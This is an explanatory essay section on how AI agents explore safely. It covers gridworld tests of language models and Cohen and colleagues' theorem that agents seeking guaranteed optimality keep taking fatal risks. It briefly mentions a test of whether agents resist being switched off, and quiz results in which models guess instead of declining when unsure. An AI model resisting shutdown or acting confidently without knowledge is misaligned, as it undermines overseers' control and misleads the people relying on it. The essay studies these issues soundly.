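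Language models get much of this knowledge from text. Çağatan and Zhao gave four models a maze in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. The prompts showed only the map, the agent's symbol and the possible moves, with no mention of rewards or dangers. All four models scored close to the maximum of about 45, with averages from 43.7 to 46.0. Their training data may have included these mazes, which is one reason Çağatan and Zhao left descriptions out of the prompts.

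The same models did badly in a maze where the position of the lava changed. Their average scores ranged from −54.7 to −6.5, against a maximum of about 40. Recognising the lava wasn't enough to avoid it, because the models could still misjudge where they were. GPT-5-mini went round the lava in one attempt, but in another it wrongly concluded that it was level with a gap and moved up while there was still lava above it.

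A high safety score can also come from a mistake. In a test of whether agents resist being switched off, one version of Qwen3 got close to the top score because it misidentified the switch-off square as an object to collect and walked straight into it.

Prior knowledge can also discourage an agent from learning more. Ye and colleagues attribute acting too soon to it, and Wang and Uchibe found a similar effect in their grid world. When their two learners relied fully on each other's early guesses, information about punishment spread poorly and the agent took risky shortcuts. Giving 30% to 60% of the weight to treating all actions equally balanced speed and safety better. This suggests that designers should be firmer about what an agent must avoid than about what it should prefer.

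Other agents' accidents are an especially useful source of knowledge. Suppose 100 agents each make 10,000 decisions and pick at random 1% of the time, as in the earlier example. Together they will take the harmful action about 1,000 times. If they share a record of accidents and each excludes any action on it, the first accident could prevent the rest. But the record has to describe the circumstances well, or the agents will avoid actions everywhere that are harmful only in one place. Neither the robot experiments nor the language-model experiments tested such a record, so this part of the idea still has to pass the third test.

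### When psychologists borrowed from engineers

When researchers use an existing engineering rule to analyse human data, the data can seem to give the rule independent support. Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt in 2015, and Schulz and colleagues used it to analyse people's choices the following year. CVaR also came from outside psychology, and Shen and Dayan later used it to describe the behaviour of mice.

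Pessimistic learning has a similar history. Mahajan and Seymour describe a method from 2003 that values a future situation as

V = (1 − β) × best outcome + β × worst outcome

where β sets how pessimistic the agent is. If the best outcome is worth 10 points and the worst −50, the situation is worth 4 points with β at 0.1 and −8 with β at 0.3. In 2020, Sam Zorowitz and colleagues used the same formula to explain why anxious people avoid situations far removed from any real threat. A high β represented the belief that they would fail to avoid the danger later.

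A good fit for such a model shows that people behave more like it than like the alternatives the researchers tried, but it doesn't show that the rule makes machines safer. A model can also fit well when people follow only part of its rule, since people shared SafeOpt's preference for safe options but not its search for new ones.

Keeping a record of harm separate from reward has more independent support, because the idea arose in both brain research and engineering. Research on how brains process reward and punishment inspired MaxPain and related work that uses separate learners for the two. Engineers had already separated harm from reward in constrained decision problems, which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in 1999 without relying on human data.

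## Which human findings do not carry over to machines?

People may explore in a certain way for reasons that don't apply to a machine. An engineer who copies that behaviour may gain nothing, or may make the machine less safe.

### Noise as a cheap way to explore

Random exploration may suit people because it lets them explore without working out which option they would learn most from. A program can often do that calculation. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show how to calculate how much an agent can expect to learn from one more play of a slot machine that either pays or doesn't. If every payout rate is equally likely at the start, the first play provides 0.28 bits of information on average, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. After five wins and five losses, the next play provides only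 0.058 bits, and after fifty of each, 0.007. A program can compare these figures for two slot machines and play the one with the higher figure, without choosing at random.

Working out the best test gets harder as problems grow. Cohen and colleagues ran their agents on a grid of only 100 squares and planned only six steps ahead, but they still couldn't evaluate every possible sequence of moves and results, so they used random samples of possible futures. In such problems, adding noise still takes much less computation than working out the best test.

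Deliberate randomness also helps when many agents work separately from the same data. Suppose ten copies of a program must each test one of ten equally promising materials. They all test the same material if they follow the same fixed rule, but test about 6.5 different materials on average if each picks at random. A scheduler that gives each copy its own material covers all ten, so randomness is most useful when the copies can't coordinate.

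An agent may also need randomness to stay within a limit on average harm. Kushwaha and colleagues note that an agent with several such limits sometimes has to mix its actions at random to meet them exactly. The same can happen with one limit. Suppose a fast route earns 10 points and causes 8 units of harm, a slow route earns 4 points and causes 2 units, and the limit is an average of 5 units. An agent that always takes the slow route earns 4 points per trip. If it chooses its route by tossing a fair coin before each trip, it averages 7 points and exactly 5 units of harm. This randomness isn't exploration, because the agent already knows both routes. Mixing the routes also doesn't work if the limit applies to every trip, since the fast route always exceeds it.

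### Avoiding the unknown to save memory

When the players in Abir and colleagues' study knew almost nothing about either table, they went back to the one they knew better. If they did this because their memory was limited, a program that can store every card has no need to do the same. Doing so would only slow its learning about the tables it knew least.

Machines have computational limits too. Mahajan and Seymour note that an agent using CVaR must track the whole distribution of possible outcomes, which can take a lot of computation. They describe animals' built-in biases as less accurate but say they require less computation. A small robot with a slow processor might need similar shortcuts, although its designers could do much of the calculation beforehand on a larger computer.

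A machine may still need to avoid the unknown because it could be dangerous, but then its caution should depend on the possible harm, not on its total uncertainty. If it followed the human pattern, it would be too willing to try a single unfamiliar action that might do permanent damage, and it would explore too little in a harmless simulator.

### No human value to copy

There is no standard human information bonus that an engineer could put into a program, because the bonus varies so much between tasks and between people.

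A single animal's caution changes with its needs. Mahajan and Seymour describe research in which hunger or thirst suppressed lasting pain, so that getting food or water took priority over tending an injury. A low battery might be the nearest equivalent for a delivery robot, but it should not make the robot less careful around pedestrians.

A number fitted in one model may also mean something different in another. For example, one version of CVaR applies α, its fraction of worst cases, once to the total result of a whole sequence of choices, while another applies it again at every step. With an α of 10% and two independent steps, the stepwise version concentrates on the 1% of cases where both steps go badly. Even so, in early results that Mahajan and Seymour report from a game about inflating a balloon, the version that applied α once was more cautious within a single trial than the stepwise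 version with the same α. An engineer who took α from one version and used it in the other could therefore get an agent with a quite different attitude to risk.

The direction of a human effect can still be useful when its size is not. People value information more when they will have more chances to use it, and an agent should too, but its designers can calculate how much more rather than copy the amount from people. The sizes measured in people are more useful when a program has to predict human behavior, as when a teaching program estimates how soon a student will try a new method.

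### Harm to other people

Fear and pain mainly protect the animal that feels them. An AI agent's mistakes mostly harm others, and an agent that deletes a customer's files feels no pain. Mahajan and Seymour note that methods with a separate limit on harm need an explicit signal that the agent can measure. In Kushwaha and colleagues' formulation, designers write a separate cost function for each kind of harm and set a limit for each.

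Any harm the designers don't measure counts as zero. Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers and may cause at most five minutes of downtime a month. If it accidentally publishes customers' private records while the servers keep running, it has caused no measured harm. The designers can add a limit on published records only if they think of that risk.

Robots come closer to having a body to protect. According to Mahajan and Seymour, engineers can have a robot predict its sensor readings from its motor commands and treat a large error as a sign of a fault. This could reveal a jammed joint, but it would not detect the harm if the arm moved exactly as predicted and spilled hot coffee on someone.

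These problems affect the signal more than the design. A separate record of harm can store other people's losses as easily as the agent's own, if someone measures them. Mahajan and Seymour describe a model in which an animal probes its own injury, despite the drawbacks, because learning how bad it is can prevent larger losses later. An agent could similarly check for damage after an unfamiliar action, for example by comparing a database with its backup, instead of waiting for a complaint.

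### A rare accident, ten times a day

Suppose a way of working causes a serious accident in one task out of 100,000. A person who does 20 such tasks a day, 250 days a year, will have one accident every 20 years on average. Her chance of having none in a given year is about 95%, so her own experience gives her little reason to change.

If copies of an AI agent work the same way and do a million tasks a day, they will cause about ten accidents a day. To reduce this to one accident a year, designers would have to make accidents 3,650 times rarer, or one in 365 million tasks. To be 95% sure from experience alone that they had succeeded, they would need about 1.1 billion tasks without an accident, which would take three years at that pace.

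The average can also hide how accidents cluster. Different people make different mistakes, but copies of one model share the same weights and are likely to misread the same situation in the same way. An average of ten accidents a day could mean about ten on most days, or none for 999 days and then 10,000 on one day, when an update to widely used software triggers the same mistake everywhere.

Having many copies also helps, because only a few need to run a test for all of them to use the result. Suppose designers try the new way of working on 1,000 tasks a day instead of a million. With the same risk of one accident in 100,000 tasks, the first accident would come after about 100 days on average, and the designers could stop the trial immediately. If all the copies had adopted the new way together, there would have been about ten accidents on the first day. Starting slowly doesn't change the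 risk of each task, but it limits the harm before anyone can react.

This only works if someone notices the accident and traces it to its cause. If the harm appears months later, as it might after a subtle error in a medical record, a small trial could look successful until long after all the copies had switched.

### Knowing what one does not know

An agent that is careful only when it is unsure will be careless whenever it is wrongly confident. In Mahajan and colleagues' fear model, caution depends instead on recent surprises, so the learner doesn't have to judge its own knowledge. But an agent that has done a thousand routine tasks has had few surprises, so it could be least cautious when it enters an unfamiliar system.

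A quiz of 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics gives some evidence of how often current models act as if they know something when they don't. It is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Wrong answers lose points, while declining to answer neither earns nor loses any. The guessing rate is how often a model guesses, rather than declining, on the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

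The table shows results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Published | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

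Knowing more doesn't by itself make a model better at recognising what it doesn't know. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten percentage points more than Argon, but it also guessed more often. Judging from its figures, about 7% of the answers Carbon gave were wrong. If it had guessed as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, about 30% would have been wrong.

Guessing rates can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on an older version of the quiz, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Newer models don't always guess less, as the rise from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra shows.

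Training and testing may encourage guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that if wrong answers carry no penalty, models and the companies that train them have an incentive to attempt every question. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average, but it would lose 0.6 if each wrong answer lost a point. Artificial Analysis adds that attempts that might fail can be useful in other work, such as writing new software features. A model that learned to try things there could do the same where a failed attempt does harm.

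Suppose an agent should ask for help with 100 actions because it doesn't know whether they are safe. If it went ahead without asking as often as GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in the quiz, it would take 59 of those actions unchecked, compared with four at Argon's rate.

A quiz is only indirect evidence about actions, though. Nothing bad happened when a model guessed wrong, and the same model might be more careful before deleting a file. The guessing rate also doesn't measure how well a model can judge its own uncertainty. A model might be able to tell that it is unsure and answer anyway, in which case it would need training to act on its uncertainty rather than a better estimate of it.

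Designers could also require a person's approval for any action that can't be undone, however sure the agent is. This would slow down some safe actions, but it would let a person stop harmful ones that the agent was wrongly sure about.

### Why an agent that tries everything may destroy itself

Better judgement about uncertainty wouldn't remove every danger. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent starts with no knowledge of which worlds are possible, and is guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible in all of them, it can't stay safe in a world with recurring chances of destruction.

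They consider an agent that gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. It can't rule out in advance any world whose behaviour a computer program could calculate, including worlds with an element of chance. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1 in every such world,

V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0

Here hₜ is everything that happened before step t. V* is the highest average reward any strategy could achieve from that point, with later rewards counting for less, and V is the average reward the agent's own strategy would achieve, weighted the same way.

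This is a weak requirement, because the agent only has to do as well as possible from wherever it is. An agent in a pit with no exit counts as optimal, since no other strategy could do better from there.

The theorem's one assumption about the real world, called "No Heaven", is that no course of action leads to nearly the maximum reward forever. A danger counts as remaining within reach if a recognisable situation occurs infinitely often and following a particular plan in that situation always has at least some fixed chance, ε, of destroying the agent.

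The core of the proof can be told with a red button that the agent can press whenever it likes:

1. Suppose the agent presses the button exactly seven times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second world that behaves just like the real one until the eighth press, which brings the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes an eighth press, so everything it sees fits both worlds equally well.
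4. In the second world, the maximum reward is always one press away and the agent never takes it. The gap between V* and V therefore never closes.
5. An asymptotically optimal agent must close that gap in every possible world, so it can't stop after seven presses. The same argument rules out any other finite number.

The agent must therefore keep pressing the button forever. If each press destroys it with probability at least ε, its probability of surviving n presses is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, this upper limit is 37% after 100 presses, 0.7% after 500 and 0.004% after 1,000, and it keeps falling towards zero.

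The only other possibility is that the agent can no longer reach the danger, for example because someone removes the button. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. A real-world agent that had lost every means of destroying itself would also have lost many ordinary abilities.

The theorem is less alarming in practice than it sounds, because it sets no minimum rate for these dangerous tries. At a 1% risk per press, an agent has about an even chance of surviving 69 presses. If it waited one day before the first press and doubled the wait before each later one, reaching the 69th would take far longer than the universe has existed.

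The theorem also doesn't apply to every agent that explores. According to Cohen and colleagues, an epsilon-greedy agent whose random picks become rarer over time can miss opportunities that come up even more rarely, so it isn't asymptotically optimal in every possible world. Such an agent may still have a fatal accident, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. A version of Thompson sampling, by contrast, does as well as possible on average over time, and Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker form of the theorem for such agents. People's choices partly resemble Thompson sampling in bandit tasks, but no choice in those tasks is fatal, so the resemblance doesn't show that Thompson sampling is safe where one mistake can be fatal.

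### Giving up the guarantee, or asking a mentor

An agent can avoid this outcome by accepting that it may never find the best option. As a child, one of the paper's three authors wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could never be completely sure he was right.

Cohen and colleagues show with a small example that an agent that maximises its expected reward may also stop exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of one half. Action 1 has a 50% chance of never giving a reward. Otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. Each later reward counts for 10% less than the one before. At the start, trying action 1 once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. Another try would then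 lower the expected value to at most about 0.46, so the agent sticks with action 0. If action 1 starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent never finds out and gets only half of the possible reward from then on.

Prior knowledge can help an agent avoid the danger without giving up so much. The proof depends on the agent taking seriously the possibility that the eighth press of a dangerous button brings permanent bliss. An agent that already has good reason to rule this out doesn't have to test it.

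A mentor can supply knowledge that the agent lacks. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It lets the mentor choose its action more often when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. The rest of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs.

A proof shows that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. The proof assumes that rewards in the distant future count for little and that the mentor's way of acting is among the possibilities Mentee considers from the start.

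Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in simulated 10-by-10 grids with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, one of which used Thompson sampling. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed only about 7% of its moves to the mentor.

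This is a favourable test, because the mentor knew about every trap. A mentor who doesn't recognise a danger may still avoid it by keeping to familiar routines. Cohen and colleagues see this as an advantage over having a person veto the agent's risky actions. They also compare mentoring with childhood, when parents try to let children make only the mistakes they can recover from.

Even with a perfect mentor, only Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it can still generalise wrongly from what it has seen and enter a trap that it mistakes for a reward.
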